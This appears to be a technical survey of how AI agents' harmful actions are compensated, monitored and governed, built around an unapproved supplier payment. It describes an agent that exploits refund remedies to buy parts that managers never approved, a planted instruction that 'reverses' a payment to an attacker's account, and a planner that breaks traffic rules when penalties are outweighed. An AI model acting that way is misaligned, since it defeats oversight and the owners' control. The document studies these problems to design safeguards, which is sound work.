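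The tests provide little evidence about compensation because Chang and Geng give no success rates for SagaLLM, and changing a timetable does not reverse anything that has taken effect. They write that only SagaLLM handled the accident correctly, but in the schedule they print for OpenAI's o1, everyone reaches the wedding by 2:40, in time for the photographs at 3:00.

### RAC: compensations from a log

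RAC has no advance plan. It works from a record of what the agent has done:

1. Before each tool call, RAC adds an entry to a permanent log. Afterwards it marks the call as completed or failed.
2. If a failure looks temporary, RAC waits and tries the call again.
3. If that doesn't work, it asks a language model for another tool that could do the same job and tries that.
4. If that fails too, RAC works backwards through the log and runs the compensation for each completed call.
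5. It gives the agent a summary of what failed and what it has reversed, and the agent continues from there.

Steps 2 and 3 are forward recovery, and step 4 is backward recovery. Perera and colleagues call the method deterministic, but the term fits the order of the steps better than their content, since a language model may judge whether the error is temporary, pick the alternative and guess the compensations.

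RAC reverses everything in the agent's log. If the purchasing agent had correctly paid 19 invoices and the twentieth payment failed, RAC would try to reverse all 19. Perera and colleagues reason that once retries and alternatives have failed, reversing only part of the work is unlikely to save the task. This is plausible for a single trip but not for a series of unrelated invoices. To avoid reversing the correct payments, the company would have to run a separate agent, with its own log, for each invoice.

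According to the published pseudocode, RAC also stops at the first compensation that fails and reports the error to the user. This is right if the supplier refuses the refund, because the ledger should still show the payment. But the correction email comes first, so if the mail server rejects it, RAC never requests the refund.

### What the comparison measured

Perera and colleagues compared RAC with SagaLLM and with a plain LangGraph agent, mostly using Gemini 2.5 Flash. They could not get SagaLLM's published code to run and got no reply from its developers, so they repaired it themselves. The original system might have done better or worse than the repaired version.

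On τ²-Bench, the set of customer-service tasks, the results were:

| | Plain agent | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, airline | 82% | 97% | 97% |
| Success, shop | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Success, telephone company | 45% | 100% | 99% |
| Tasks completed, telephone company | 1% | 2% | 99% |
| Tokens used, telephone company | 49,000 | 100,000 | 176,000 |

SagaLLM scored 100% for the telephone company while completing almost none of the tasks, because success includes cases in which the agent declined the task and left no side effects. RAC completed nearly all of them, at a higher cost. Perera and colleagues think the recovery prompts RAC adds explain the improvement, so it may have little to do with compensation.

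They also ran five REALM-Bench problems whose descriptions mention the possible failures. In the main results table, the only failure was in one of SagaLLM's 15 runs. Even the plain agent succeeded every time, so these problems did not require a special recovery system. RAC's record is unclear for one problem, planning a Thanksgiving dinner. The main table lists three successes in three runs, but the text calls the problem an exception and a later table lists one success.

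The two systems differed far more in time, tokens and compensations. On the wedding problem without the accident, SagaLLM took 646 seconds and 250,000 tokens, compared with 15 seconds and 10,000 tokens for RAC. On the dinner problem, SagaLLM carried out 137 compensations and RAC carried out none. Perera and colleagues attribute this to replanning, since SagaLLM may reverse completed work each time it revises its plan. In a benchmark these reversals only waste time, but if each one cost the purchasing company a $150 fee, 137 of them would cost $20,550.

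Perera and colleagues then wrote three problems with failures that the description does not mention. The table gives the number of successes in three runs, first with Gemini 2.5 Flash and then with the stronger GPT-5.4:

| Problem | Plain agent | Agent with recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines break down temporarily | 0, 0 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |
| Machines break down permanently | 0, 3 | 0, 3 | 2, 0 | 3, 3 |
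| The third of three flight bookings always fails | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 2, 0 |

The flight problem is the closest to a saga, because the agent has to cancel the first two bookings so that none remain. RAC managed this in two of three runs with the weaker model and in none with the stronger one. Perera and colleagues suspect that the stronger model hallucinated. With the weaker model, the results list 15 compensations for RAC where two would have been enough, perhaps because the agent rebooked the flights after each reversal.

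With permanently broken machines, the stronger model succeeded even without RAC by recognising that the task was impossible. SagaLLM did badly in this scenario. In an extra run without limits on tokens or planning rounds, it replanned ten times, carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensations and used five million tokens before it gave up. There is good evidence that RAC reduces cost, but two successes in six runs provide little evidence about whether it leaves a clean state after a multi-step failure.

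### Tools without a known compensation

If RAC finds no compensation for a tool, it assumes that the tool has no side effects. Perera and colleagues defend this assumption with the example of a command that prints text. The command has no "unprint" counterpart, and reporting that as an error would interrupt many harmless tasks.

The assumption fails for the actions that matter most. There is no tool for unsending an email, so RAC would skip the agent's message to the supplier as if it had no effect to undo. In Waghmare and Sufi's registry, more than half of the tools that change something are labeled "irreversible". A missing compensation is thus at least as likely to mean that the effect can't be undone as that there is nothing to undo.

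A system can avoid the mistake without interrupting anyone if it has separate labels for tools that only read data and tools whose compensation is unknown. During a rollback, it would skip calls to read-only tools and list calls to tools with unknown compensation as unresolved, as Atomix does when a cancellation leaves a cost. Perera and colleagues leave the problem to future work and suggest letting the user decide or asking a language model whether the tool has side effects.

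### A forbidden payment that succeeds

RAC starts its recovery when a call fails, for example with an error message or a timeout. The unapproved payment produces neither, because the bank accepts the $4,800 and confirms the transfer. RAC therefore logs the call as completed, and the agent moves on to the email.

Khan constructs another case of this kind. An agent reads that a trip starts on 14 June and spends several seconds writing the flight booking. Meanwhile the user changes the date to 21 June. The agent then books the flight for 14 June, even though every part of the system works without an error.

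RAC also has a second trigger: a developer can write a prompt that describes an unacceptable result, and RAC scans completed calls for it. The company could have it look for large payments without an approval, but the scan happens right after the call, at 09:02, when the manager still has a day to approve. RAC would either reverse a payment that might turn out to be fine or let it through. By 09:02 the next morning, when it is clear whether the payment is a violation, the agent has finished and there is no new call to scan. SagaLLM's checks also run during the task, so with either system, something outside the agent's run has to start the compensation.

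### Who may authorise a compensation

Refund requests and correcting emails are themselves tool calls with side effects, so the company has to decide whether the agent's permission to pay also covers them.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes a design that authorizes compensating actions in advance. One component decides whether an agent may act, and the company's network, identity, device and data controls enforce the decision. A policy that permits an action under some condition also permits the compensation if that condition later becomes false. For example, a policy might permit a payment on the condition that a manager approves it within 24 hours. If the manager doesn't approve it in time, the system already has permission to request a refund without waiting for anyone.

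This is convenient for late verdicts, but it can permit too much. A company that would accept a $150 fee might not accept one of $2,000, so the policy should set a limit. The email needs separate treatment because Tallam requires explicit permission for any action that nobody can compensate for, and a correction can't be unsent either. The design is also largely untested. Tallam has built the part that makes the decisions but has not yet evaluated the whole system with a live agent.

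Zhang takes a stricter view. Agent libOS does not currently compensate for external effects, and restoring a checkpoint does not undo them. If a later version adds compensation, each compensating action would count as a new operation with its own permission, its own audit record, and a separate check on where information is going. For an ordinary operation to proceed, the agent must, among other things, still be running and have permission for that particular operation, and the operation must fit its task and budget.

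The extra checks protect against false repairs. An attacker could plant an instruction to "reverse" a payment by sending the money to a new account, and a system that approved anything called a compensation might carry it out. The checks also delay legitimate repairs. The purchasing agent finished at 09:03 the previous day, so under these conditions another process would have to request the refund, and somebody would have to give that process permission first. A company could combine the two approaches by writing the refund into its policy in advance and still checking the recipient and the amount when the refund is requested.

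Both designs assume that one organisation controls the permissions. Bhatia and Neuman consider a task that spans two organisations, in which a user's assistant pays a deposit to reserve an apartment and then hands the paperwork to the letting agency's agent. If something goes wrong at that stage, a compensating action in the assistant's plan is of little use, because the agency's agent has never seen the plan. It has received only a capability token, a digital credential that specifies what its holder may do.

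They therefore propose writing the compensation into the token when the user's system issues it. For the supplier payment, such a token might contain:

```
may do          pay supplier 31 up to $5,000
condition       a manager approves within 24 hours
compensation    request a refund, accepting a fee of up to $200
valid for       payment: 1 day; compensation: 30 days
```

The last line matters because the permission to repair must last longer than the permission to act. If both expired after a day, the company would no longer have the authority to request the refund when it needed it.

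According to Bhatia and Neuman, none of the main token formats has a place for a compensation. It is also hard to tell every recipient that the task has failed and that the compensation is now due, because recipients can verify many tokens without contacting the issuer. Checking with the issuer each time would solve this, but it would give up much of what makes those tokens useful.

They also worry that reliable compensation could make developers careless. If a system can quietly reverse most mistakes, its developers may let the agent act on weaker evidence of what the user wants, while others pay the fees. Bhatia and Neuman suggest that every compensation should lower the reputation score of the agent that made it necessary, even if the repair fully succeeds. Nobody has yet measured whether reliable compensation makes agent developers less careful, and researchers still dispute whether seatbelts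 and better brakes make drivers take more risks.

A token cannot establish who is responsible for the repair. If the supplier's agent causes the failure but the company's agent wrote the refund into the token, the two firms need to agree by contract which of them must carry out the refund.

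## Starting compensation from a late verdict

The purchasing agent finished almost a day before the deadline, so the monitor's verdict has to trigger the compensation. A recovery program must then determine from the verdict which actions to reverse. Colombo, Pace and Abela (2010), in *Compensation-Aware Runtime Monitoring*, solved a simpler version of this problem, in which the verdict comes late only because the monitor is slow.

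### A monitor that makes up for its own delay

A busy payment system can put its events in a buffer and carry on, while the monitor reads them in order when it can. If the monitor finds a violation, Colombo and colleagues reverse whatever the system has done since, using four rules:

1. The system may act at any time, and each action joins the end of the buffer.
2. The monitor may take the oldest action out of the buffer at any time and check it.
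3. Once the monitor has found a violation, the system stops.
4. The system then compensates for the newest action in the buffer, removes it, and repeats this until the buffer is empty.

Suppose the agent pays an account that is not on the company's supplier list, marks the invoice as paid and books a delivery slot. The monitor reads the payment only after all three:

```
trace so far                         buffer            monitor
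pay                                  pay               busy
pay mark                             pay mark          busy
pay mark book                        pay mark book     busy
pay mark book                        mark book         reads "pay": violation
pay mark book unbook                 mark              agent stopped
pay mark book unbook unmark          (empty)           agent stopped
```

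If every compensation perfectly cancels its action, an action directly followed by its compensation can be removed from the trace. Removing `book unbook` leaves `pay mark unmark`, and removing `mark unmark` leaves `pay`. A monitor that never lagged would have produced the same trace, because it would have stopped the agent immediately after the payment. Colombo and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, a lagging monitor with compensation always produces exactly the same set of traces after cancellation as a monitor that never lags.

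The proof has two directions. The easy one is that a lagging monitor may happen to read each action at once, so it can produce every trace of the monitor that keeps pace. For the other direction, they show by induction that every stopped run with an empty buffer has the same form:

```
w1  w2  (compensations of w2, newest first)
```

Here `w1` ends with the violating action, and `w2` is whatever the system did after that before it stopped. The last action of `w2` is directly followed by its own compensation. Removing that pair brings the next pair together, and so on until only `w1` is left. The compensations must run in reverse order, as in a saga. Nothing cancels in the trace `pay mark book unmark unbook`, because no action is directly followed by its compensation.

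Colombo and colleagues acknowledge that a compensation rarely cancels an action perfectly. For example, a bank may reverse a cash withdrawal but keep its charges. They still assume perfect cancellation in order to check that the method triggers the right compensations in the right order. Under this assumption, an email and its correction would also cancel out, even though they may not in practice.

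A second theorem shows that the system can wait for the monitor during some periods and run ahead during others without changing the possible traces. The company could make the agent wait before each payment and let it run ahead the rest of the time. To switch back to waiting, the system has to pause until the monitor has emptied the buffer. Colombo and colleagues had not yet implemented this step in 2010.

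### The Entropay case study

They applied the method to Entropay, an online service whose customers load money onto prepaid cards. Entropay was convenient because its software already included compensations for its transactions. Each rule also concerned a single customer or card, so the system could stop one customer without stopping the whole service. For security reasons, the monitor could not run synchronously with Entropay, so it read the company's log entries from a database.

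| Type of rule | Example | Response to a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Life cycle | A customer must log in before making a transfer | Stop the customer's operations and reverse the transfer |
| Time | Entropay must freeze an account after six months without use | Freeze the account and reverse everything done since the freeze was due |
| Rights | Some transactions need a particular permission | Reverse the transaction |
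| Amounts | Limits apply to the number and value of transactions | Reverse the excess |

The study covered 300,000 users and about a million cards. The monitor found missing log entries, users in the wrong state (for example, still active when their accounts should have been frozen), and users who had exceeded their spending limit. Colombo and colleagues do not report how many violations there were or how many compensations ran. They write that the monitor identified the actions to reverse, after which the company could notify an operator or start its own error handling. The study is therefore better evidence that late violations can be found at this scale than that they can be repaired.

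The missing log entries are a problem for the method itself because the monitor can compensate only for recorded actions. If the log lacked the agent's email to the supplier, the recovery program would never send a correction.

Colombo and colleagues also note that every action has its own fixed compensation. They could not define one compensation for a group of actions, or declare a group final. In a follow-up paper, *Programming Compensations for System-Monitor Synchronisation*, Colombo and Pace point out that the right compensation also depends on the circumstances. Cancelling a transfer might be free during a promotion, cost a fee at other times, and be impossible once the goods it paid for have shipped. They propose a separate compensation manager that follows the events and keeps an up-to-date list of what to do if a violation is detected.

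### Finding the action at fault

The cancelled trace still contains `pay`, so the money is still in the unlisted account. *Safer asynchronous runtime monitoring using compensations* (Colombo, Pace and Abela, 2012), the longer version of the work, describes the goal as restoring the state just after the anomaly. Reversing the anomaly itself is a further step. Entropay's responses include it for forbidden transfers and excess amounts, but the theorem does not cover it.

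A deadline rule creates a bigger gap. Suppose the monitor is five minutes behind on the second morning, and another agent has just paid an invoice that a manager approved in advance:

```
09:02            the agent pays $4,800
09:03            the agent emails the supplier
09:02 next day   the window closes with no approval
09:04 next day   another agent pays an approved invoice
09:07 next day   the monitor reads the 09:02 deadline: violation
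```

The violating event is the closing of the window, and the only action left in the buffer is the approved payment. If the company used a single buffer, the method would reverse the approved payment and leave the $4,800 with the supplier. A separate buffer for each invoice would protect the approved payment, but the buffer for the unapproved payment would be empty, so the method would do nothing. Entropay's rule about unused accounts also has a deadline, but its harmful actions come after the deadline, whereas the $4,800 payment came a day before the window closed.

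The recovery program therefore has to search backwards from the verdict. In the worked example the first step is easy, because the Datalog program derives `violation(p1)`, which contains the payment's identifier. Under other rules, several actions may cause a violation together. Two $900 payments on one invoice exceed the $1,000 limit only when combined, and under Entropay's policy the company would reverse only the excess. If a fraud can be recognised only at the third suspicious transfer, Colombo and Pace would reverse the first two as well, although each looked acceptable at the time. The monitor cannot choose between these policies on its own, so whoever writes a rule should also specify which actions to reverse after a breach.

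An action can also need repair even if it was not a mistake. *Of Errors and Echoes* (2026), a study of how to assign responsibility for an agent's mistakes, separates the step that introduces an error from later steps that inherit it. It counts reusing a wrong product identifier as a new mistake only if the discrepancy was visible at the time and the agent could have resolved it. By this standard, the email at 09:03 is not a separate mistake, because the agent correctly reported a payment it had made, but the supplier still needs a correction.

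### How much to reverse

Suppose two other agents used the company's records later on the first morning. The right-hand column below lists what each step relied on:

```
step   time    action                                     relied on
s0     09:00   plan to settle invoice 117                 invoice 117
s1     09:01   mark invoice 117 as paid                   s0
s2     09:02   pay $4,800                                 s0
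s3     09:03   email the supplier                         s0, s2
s4     09:10   another agent pays $600                    invoice 121
s5     11:00   another agent lists all paid invoices      s1
```

| What the company reverses | Steps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The payment alone | s2 | The ledger, the email and the list still show the invoice as paid |
| The payment and everything later | s2 to s5 | An unrelated supplier loses $600, and the ledger is still wrong |
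| The payment and everything that relied on it | s2, s3 | The ledger and the list are still wrong |
| Everything that relied on the plan | s1, s2, s3, s5 | All the affected steps, and no others |

Reversing everything the agent did after the payment is the simplest method and needs no extra records, but it undoes good work and misses the ledger row, which the agent changed a minute before it paid. Following the links forward from the payment also misses the row. The search has to go back from the payment to the plan, then forward along every branch.

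*CausalFlow* (2026), a method for finding the step that made an agent fail, makes the broad assumption that each step depends on all the steps before it, although its software logs narrower links. By contrast, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, treat a later step as affected by an error only if there is an explicit link, such as a claim that cites a faulty record.

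Such links are reliable only if the system records them as it runs. Programs in the 1970s stored the reasons for each belief so that they could withdraw the belief when a reason failed. *DeepRewind* (2026) extends this work to research agents.

### Retro and Warp: undoing the cause and rerunning the rest

Computer security researchers have faced the same question after break-ins. An administrator may discover an attack weeks later, when other users' work already depends on files the attacker changed. Restoring a backup would lose all their work since then. Kim, Wang and colleagues, in *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution*, describe Retro, which repairs a Linux machine in five steps:

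1. During normal operation, Retro saves periodic copies of the files and logs which process read or wrote what.
2. The administrator starts from a symptom and follows the log back to the action that let the attacker in.
3. Retro restores the files that this action changed and treats the action as if it had never happened.
4. It reruns the legitimate actions that used those files, now with the corrected contents.
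5. If a rerun changes something else, Retro repeats the process for whatever depended on that.

Unlike plain rollback, Retro reruns legitimate actions after undoing the damage. In one test, an attacker altered database records, and a legitimate user then ran a script that updated other records in the same file. Retro restored the file and ran the user's script again, so the user's changes survived. For the purchasing company, this would mean regenerating the list of paid invoices from the corrected ledger instead of just deleting the list.

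Retro also skips rerunning an action if the corrected input is equivalent for that action. After an attacker changed the administrator's password, many programs read the password file, but few used the changed line. With this check, Retro repaired one process and four files, compared with 430 processes and 274 files without it. Similarly, if the company's list of paid invoices covered only another supplier, it would need no repair, even though the agent that wrote it had read the ledger.

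Kim and colleagues tested Retro on ten attack scenarios. Six needed no human help to repair, two needed someone to confirm that a login belonged to the attacker, and two needed someone to redo work by hand. The logging slowed a website for submitting conference papers by 35% and produced 4 GB a day. On the most demanding workloads, the slowdown reached 127% and the logs 150 GB a day. When Retro deletes old logs to save space, it can no longer repair anything from that period.

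*Intrusion Recovery for Database-backed Web Applications* (Chandra, Kim and colleagues, 2011) applies the approach to websites with a system called Warp. An administrator can change a past permission or install a security fix as of an earlier date, and Warp reruns the requests that the change may affect. It then traces the effects of only those requests that run differently this time. Warp tracks dependencies between parts of a database table, so an attack on one user doesn't require rerunning everyone's work. If a user's action no longer makes sense, such as an edit to a page that only the attacker had created, Warp saves the conflict and asks the user about it at the next login.

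A successor, *Ancora* (2025), restores a clean copy and replays only the legitimate changes. In tests on ten web applications with 20 known vulnerabilities, it was 99.9% accurate with up to 150 simultaneous connections.

None of this undoes effects outside the machine. Chandra and colleagues state that Warp cannot undo the disclosure of private data, though it can help find the affected users. Retro compensates for outside effects where it can, for instance by sending users the difference between what their screen showed and what it should have shown. Otherwise it stops and asks the administrator. A language model may change a request when it repeats it, so the company should rerun only steps that compute something, such as compiling the list of invoices, and compensate for payments and emails instead.

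### Cascading repair in agent systems

Few agent systems offer anything similar. The survey *Always-On Agents* found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. That count combines three abilities: restoring stored information, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing an effect outside the system. The last is even rarer. None of the works reported how often recovery succeeded or what resources it required.

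MemTX, the shared memory that Li and colleagues designed for agents, handles a withdrawn belief by following its recorded descendants and treating each according to its type:

| What depended on the belief | What MemTX does |
|---|---|
| Another belief | Revokes it permanently |
| A summary, profile, index entry or shared copy | Quarantines it until an agent rebuilds it from the remaining sources |
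| A reversible tool action | Records that somebody must compensate for it |
| An irreversible tool action | Records it as a leaked effect |

Suppose an agent refunds an order, and the belief that the order was eligible later turns out to be wrong. MemTX quarantines the customer profile built on that belief and flags the refund as leaked, but it does not get the money back. Even for reversible actions, MemTX only logs the duty to compensate, and another program has to carry it out.

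Li and colleagues checked the bookkeeping on 5.5 million states of a small version of the protocol and found no missed descendant. An earlier run had found one, which they fixed. Removing the cascade lowered task success by about 11 percentage points on their 90 test cases. All these results depend on recorded links. In one group of harder tests, agents copied private information into a shared summary without declaring where it came from. Every system, including MemTX, failed all of these cases, whichever model the agents used.

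A step that cites a faulty record can sometimes stay, because it may also cite a sound record that is enough to support it. Wang and colleagues therefore keep a step if at least one of its sources lies outside the affected part of the trace. This test is lenient, because a travel plan that fixes a destination and a budget is kept even if a sound source supports only the destination. On 150 constructed cases, their method recovered the right answer in 85.3%, compared with 77.3% when a language model judged what to repair, and it needed 41.8% fewer model calls. When the agent used the repaired memory again, however, the failure recurred 26.6% of the time, compared with 12.1% for the broader repair, which preserves less good work.

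*Mnemosyne* (Chang and Geng, 2026) checks each proposed compensation before it runs and rejects any that would leave other valid steps depending on something it has reversed. For example, it would not refund a reservation while shipped goods still depend on the reservation. Under such a check, a refund of the $4,800 would have to include repairs to the ledger and the list of paid invoices.

Chang and Geng also do not allow a repair to remove the evidence that triggered it unless the system has verified that the problem is gone. In the worked example, if a recovery agent deleted the fact `payment(p1, 4800, 542)`, the Datalog program could no longer derive `violation(p1)`. The monitor would then report no violation, even though the supplier still had the money.

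### When the verdict flips

The monitor first derives `violation(p1)` at 09:02 on the first day, when the violation is only provisional. Suppose the company starts its compensation immediately, and the manager approves at 15:00:

| Time | Refund at once | Wait for the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 09:05 | Requests a refund | Does nothing |
| 11:00 | Receives $4,650 | Does nothing |
| 15:00 | The approval arrives for a payment that no longer stands | The approval arrives and the payment stands |
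| 15:05 | Pays the supplier $4,800 again | Does nothing |
| Cost so far | $150 and two confusing emails | None |

The problem can repeat, because the second transfer is a new payment, `p5`, and the manager's approval is for `p1`. The program therefore derives `violation(p5)` within the minute, and the company requests another refund, for another $150. This continues until somebody approves a payment before the recovery program reaches it.

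*Monitor-Oriented Compensation Programming Through Compensating Automata* (Colombo and Pace, 2013) provides for compensations that may themselves need compensation, and lets a compensation pause when new facts could change it. In the paper's example, a customer does not acknowledge a delivery and the goods come back. The system suspends the cancellation of the order while it checks the address. If the address was wrong, the system ships the goods again; otherwise, it resumes the cancellation. The purchasing company could likewise check for an approval before each compensating step. If an approval arrived after the correction email but before the refund, the company could skip the refund and would only have to explain the email.

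Whether to wait at all is a question of cost. Let `q` be the chance that no approval arrives, `F` the cost of the refund, `R` the cost of paying again after an approval, and `W` the extra loss if the company waits until the deadline and the violation settles. The expected costs are:

```
refund now    F + (1 − q) × R
wait          q × (F + W)

refunding now is cheaper if    (1 − q) × (F + R) < q × W
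```

Suppose managers fail to approve 5% of payments, a refund costs $150, and paying again costs $50 in staff time. Refunding before the manager decides wastes $200 if the payment is later approved, so the expected waste is 0.95 × $200 = $190. Refunding now is therefore worthwhile only if waiting would add more than $190 / 0.05 = $3,800 to the loss on an unapproved payment. For an ordinary supplier that will still give the same refund tomorrow, the company should wait.

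Unlike compensation, containment limits further harm without reversing what has happened, and the company can lift it later. It could stop the agent from booking a delivery, mark the ledger row "approval pending", or hold further payments to the same supplier. If a hold costs `H`, is free to lift and prevents the whole extra loss, it is worthwhile when `H < q × W`. If the hold costs $5, the extra loss only has to exceed $100. As a rule of thumb, containment that can be lifted may start on a provisional violation, but compensation should wait for a settled one.

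Existing systems already distinguish suspending something from undoing it. MemTX can restore a quarantined record after a new check but never a revoked one. Entropay can unfreeze an account. If fraud is suspected, Colombo and Pace prefer freezing a card to reversing the transfer of money onto it, because investigators may need the money as evidence.

A correction to the log can still overturn a settled violation, so the company should keep a record of the original payment and its refund in case it has to pay again.

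The rule of thumb fails when the cheaper remedy stops being available before the verdict is final. In the procurement system that Colombo and Pace (2013) model, a customer can cancel transport until the goods leave, after which the only compensation is to ship them back. Suppose the supplier in the worked example dispatches a heavy machine at noon, and returning it would cost $4,000 more than cancelling the order that morning. That exceeds the $3,800 threshold, so on these figures the company should cancel before noon, even though a manager may still approve the order. A better option is to ask the supplier to delay dispatch until the next morning, a form of containment that keeps the cheaper cancellation available.

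The threshold also falls quickly as an approval becomes less likely. If the company has reason to think the account belongs to a fraudster and puts the chance of no approval at 50%, an extra loss of $200 is enough to justify acting at once. A fraudster could empty the account before the deadline, and the company would lose the $4,650 it could still have recovered that morning.

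## Deciding which remedy is owed

A refund from the supplier returns most of the money, but the company may also owe the supplier an explanation and an apology for the confusion. It may need to notify its auditor, and it may want to revoke the agent's access to the bank account until somebody knows why the approval never came. If an agent emails customers' addresses to the wrong firm, there is nothing to refund, and the company can do little more than send notices and revoke the agent's access.

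The company can write the remedy into the rule before anything goes wrong, or it can work one out after the breach.

### Duties that begin with a breach

A contrary-to-duty obligation is a duty that applies only because somebody has broken another one. *Logic of Violations* (Governatori and Rotolo, 2006) gives the example of John, whose mother tells him not to touch a cake meant for dinner guests. He eats a piece, so she tells him to buy another cake or apologise. He had neither duty before he ate it. By contrast, the compensation pairs in a saga attach a reversal to an action whether or not it broke a rule.

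Governatori and Rotolo write these duties with the operator ⊗. The formula `A ⊗ B` means that A is obligatory and that, if A does not happen, B becomes obligatory and makes up for the breach. An ordinary "or" would lose this order, because a refund would satisfy the rule "approve the payment or get a refund" just as well as an approval would.

A chain can have several levels. With two levels of remedy, the payment rule might become:

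```
payment above $1,000
  ⊢  a manager approves it within 24 hours
  ⊗  the supplier refunds at least 95% within the next 7 days
  ⊗  the company suspends the agent and informs its auditor within 1 more day
```

The sign `⊢` means that the situation before it creates the duties after it. The 95% allows for the supplier's $150 fee, because otherwise a refund of $4,650 would not count.

Governatori and Rotolo call a situation ideal if it does not violate the rule, sub-ideal if it violates the first duty but satisfies a later one in the chain, and non-ideal if it violates them all. For the $4,800 payment, this gives:

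| What has happened by the tenth morning | Term in the paper | Status of the run |
|---|---|---|
| A manager approved the payment at 15:00 on the first day | Ideal | Compliant |
| No approval, but the supplier refunded $4,650 on the fourth day | Sub-ideal | Repaired |
| No approval or refund, but the company suspended the agent and informed its auditor in time | Sub-ideal | Repaired |
| None of these | Non-ideal | Unrepaired breach |

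In the third row, the run counts as repaired even though the supplier still has the money. The logic provides no way to determine whether B makes up for A, so whoever writes the chain should include only remedies they would accept as sufficient. The paper's definition also gives the second and third rows the same status. Governatori and Rotolo suggest adding degrees of violation but leave that to later work.

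The definition also doesn't account for time. On the third day, the violation is final because the approval is permanently missing, but the repair is still pending because the supplier may yet send the refund. Each level of the chain has its own deadline, and so its own verdict when that deadline passes, so the monitor needs a timer for each level.

A company's rules rarely arrive as a finished chain. The approval rule may be in the purchasing policy and the refund rule in a finance manual. Governatori and Rotolo give an inference rule that joins them:

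```
payment                ⊢  approval
payment, no approval   ⊢  refund
----------------------------------------
payment                ⊢  approval ⊗ refund
```

If a monitor checked the two rules separately, a refunded payment would satisfy the second but remain an unrepaired breach of the first. Once the rules are joined, the refund counts as repairing the breach.

Suppose a third document requires a correction to the supplier whenever an approval is missing. The same step produces a second chain, `approval ⊗ correction`, so the company must both obtain the refund and send the correction. Remedies can also conflict. If a fraud policy requires the company to leave unapproved money where it is as evidence, the third chain is `approval ⊗ no refund`. Whatever the company does after a missed approval then violates one of the chains with no remedy left. Governatori and Rotolo treat such a pair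 of remedies as an odd way of restating the original duty, because the only way to comply is to get the approval.

*A Reduction in Violation Logic* (Lang, 2020) later showed that a substantial part of this family of logics can be translated into classical modal logic, the standard framework for reasoning about what must or ought to be true.

### Remedies and consequences in ODRL

The Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL), maintained by the World Wide Web Consortium, is a standard for writing machine-readable permissions, prohibitions and duties. The news industry's standards body built its own rights format on ODRL, and at least two large publishers were using it internally, according to Copyright and Technology's *World Wide Web Consortium Embraces ODRL Rights Language* (2018). These firms mostly enforce the rights by contract, so they can use ODRL to state what each side owes without needing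 software to block anything.

W3C's *ODRL Information Model 2.2* has two ways to attach a duty to a breach. The first is a remedy, which applies when someone violates a prohibition. In one example, a firm that indexes a dataset despite being forbidden to must anonymise the data. The second is a consequence, which applies when someone fails to fulfil a duty. In another example, somebody who fails to delete a document as required must pay €10 to a charity and still delete the document.

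The company could write the payment rule either way. In shortened form, and with action names that it would have to define itself, the two versions are:

```
"prohibition": [{ "action": "payWithoutTimelyApproval",
                  "remedy": [{ "action": "obtainRefund" }] }]

"obligation":  [{ "action": "approveWithin24Hours",
                  "consequence": [{ "action": "obtainRefund" }] }]
```

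They lead to different results once the window has closed:

| Form of the rule | What the company must now do | Status afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Chain with ⊗ | Obtain the refund | Repaired |
| ODRL remedy | Obtain the refund | Not infringed |
| ODRL consequence | Obtain the refund and the approval | Fulfilled |

The consequence suits this rule badly because the approval is already too late, and a manager would have to approve a payment that the supplier has just returned. W3C discusses a similar case, in which somebody misses a deadline for delivering data and owes a $100 fine, and advises developers to let the person fulfil the original duty late. That makes sense when the recipient still wants the data.

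The remedy fits better, but it restores the status "not infringed", so a company that has refunded 40 unapproved payments has the same status as one that never made any. An auditor has to check the log to tell them apart, whereas Governatori and Rotolo's three statuses preserve the difference.

ODRL also cannot express the second level of the chain, because neither a remedy nor a consequence may have a consequence of its own. The company could list the refund and the report to the auditor as two remedies, but it would then have to carry out both every time.

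How a program should process a remedy is still unsettled. W3C's draft *Formal Semantics* defines when a prohibition is active and when an action violates it. It mentions that a prohibition may include a remedy but does not yet specify how to compute the result.

Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026), in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, point out that ODRL has no enforcement model and no method for tracking a duty from creation to completion. Their prototype, AgenticRei, tracks duties. For example, if it permits an agent to install software, it also registers a duty to notify the head of security by a deadline, and alerts somebody if the deadline passes. In their payments example, the agent must file a report with the US financial authorities within 15 days of a large payment, unless the customer belongs to an exempt class. Permitted actions create these duties,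 but a refund owed after a breach would need the same tracking.

The prototype can't yet verify that somebody has fulfilled a duty. Joshi and colleagues plan to accept signed receipts from the organisation that received the notice or report. A receipt from the bank would be better evidence that the supplier payment was refunded than the agent's statement that it had asked for a refund.

### When a remedy becomes a price

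Suppose the supplier reserves scarce parts for anyone who has paid. A purchasing agent could pay for parts that no manager wants to approve, keep them reserved for a day or two, then take the refund. The reservation costs $150. Every run counts as repaired, or under the ODRL remedy as "not infringed", although managers have lost control over what the company orders.

Governatori and Rotolo write that a person bound by a rule with a sanction can understand it as "do x or you will be sanctioned". They still rank doing x above accepting the sanction, and they add that the sanction has to be proportionate to the breach. But an agent that only compares what it would lose under each option will ignore the ranking.

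Tummala and Inclezan (2025), in *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance*, built a planning agent that makes this comparison deliberately. They have rescue work in mind, where breaking a minor rule may save a life, and they also want to help policymakers predict how people respond to penalties. In their test, the agent has to drive across a small town where each offence costs between one and three points:

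| Mode | Travel time | Penalty points | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 30 | 15 | Passes a "Do not enter" sign and speeds on all four stretches |
| Non-emergency | 67 | 0 | Takes a longer route and stops for a school bus |

Higher penalties would not change the emergency plan. In that mode the agent minimises time first and uses penalties only to choose between equally fast plans, so it would still commit an offence if its penalty were 50 points instead of three. Tummala and Inclezan therefore add a hard constraint for rules that protect people, such as stopping for pedestrians, and the agent discards any plan that breaks one of these rules. The constraint does not change the emergency plan in the table, which breaks only the rules on speed and entry.

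A company can do the same by deciding that, for some rules, no remedy restores compliance. A ban on paying firms under government sanctions is a good candidate. If the agent pays such a firm, the run should still count as an unrepaired breach even if the company recovers all the money.

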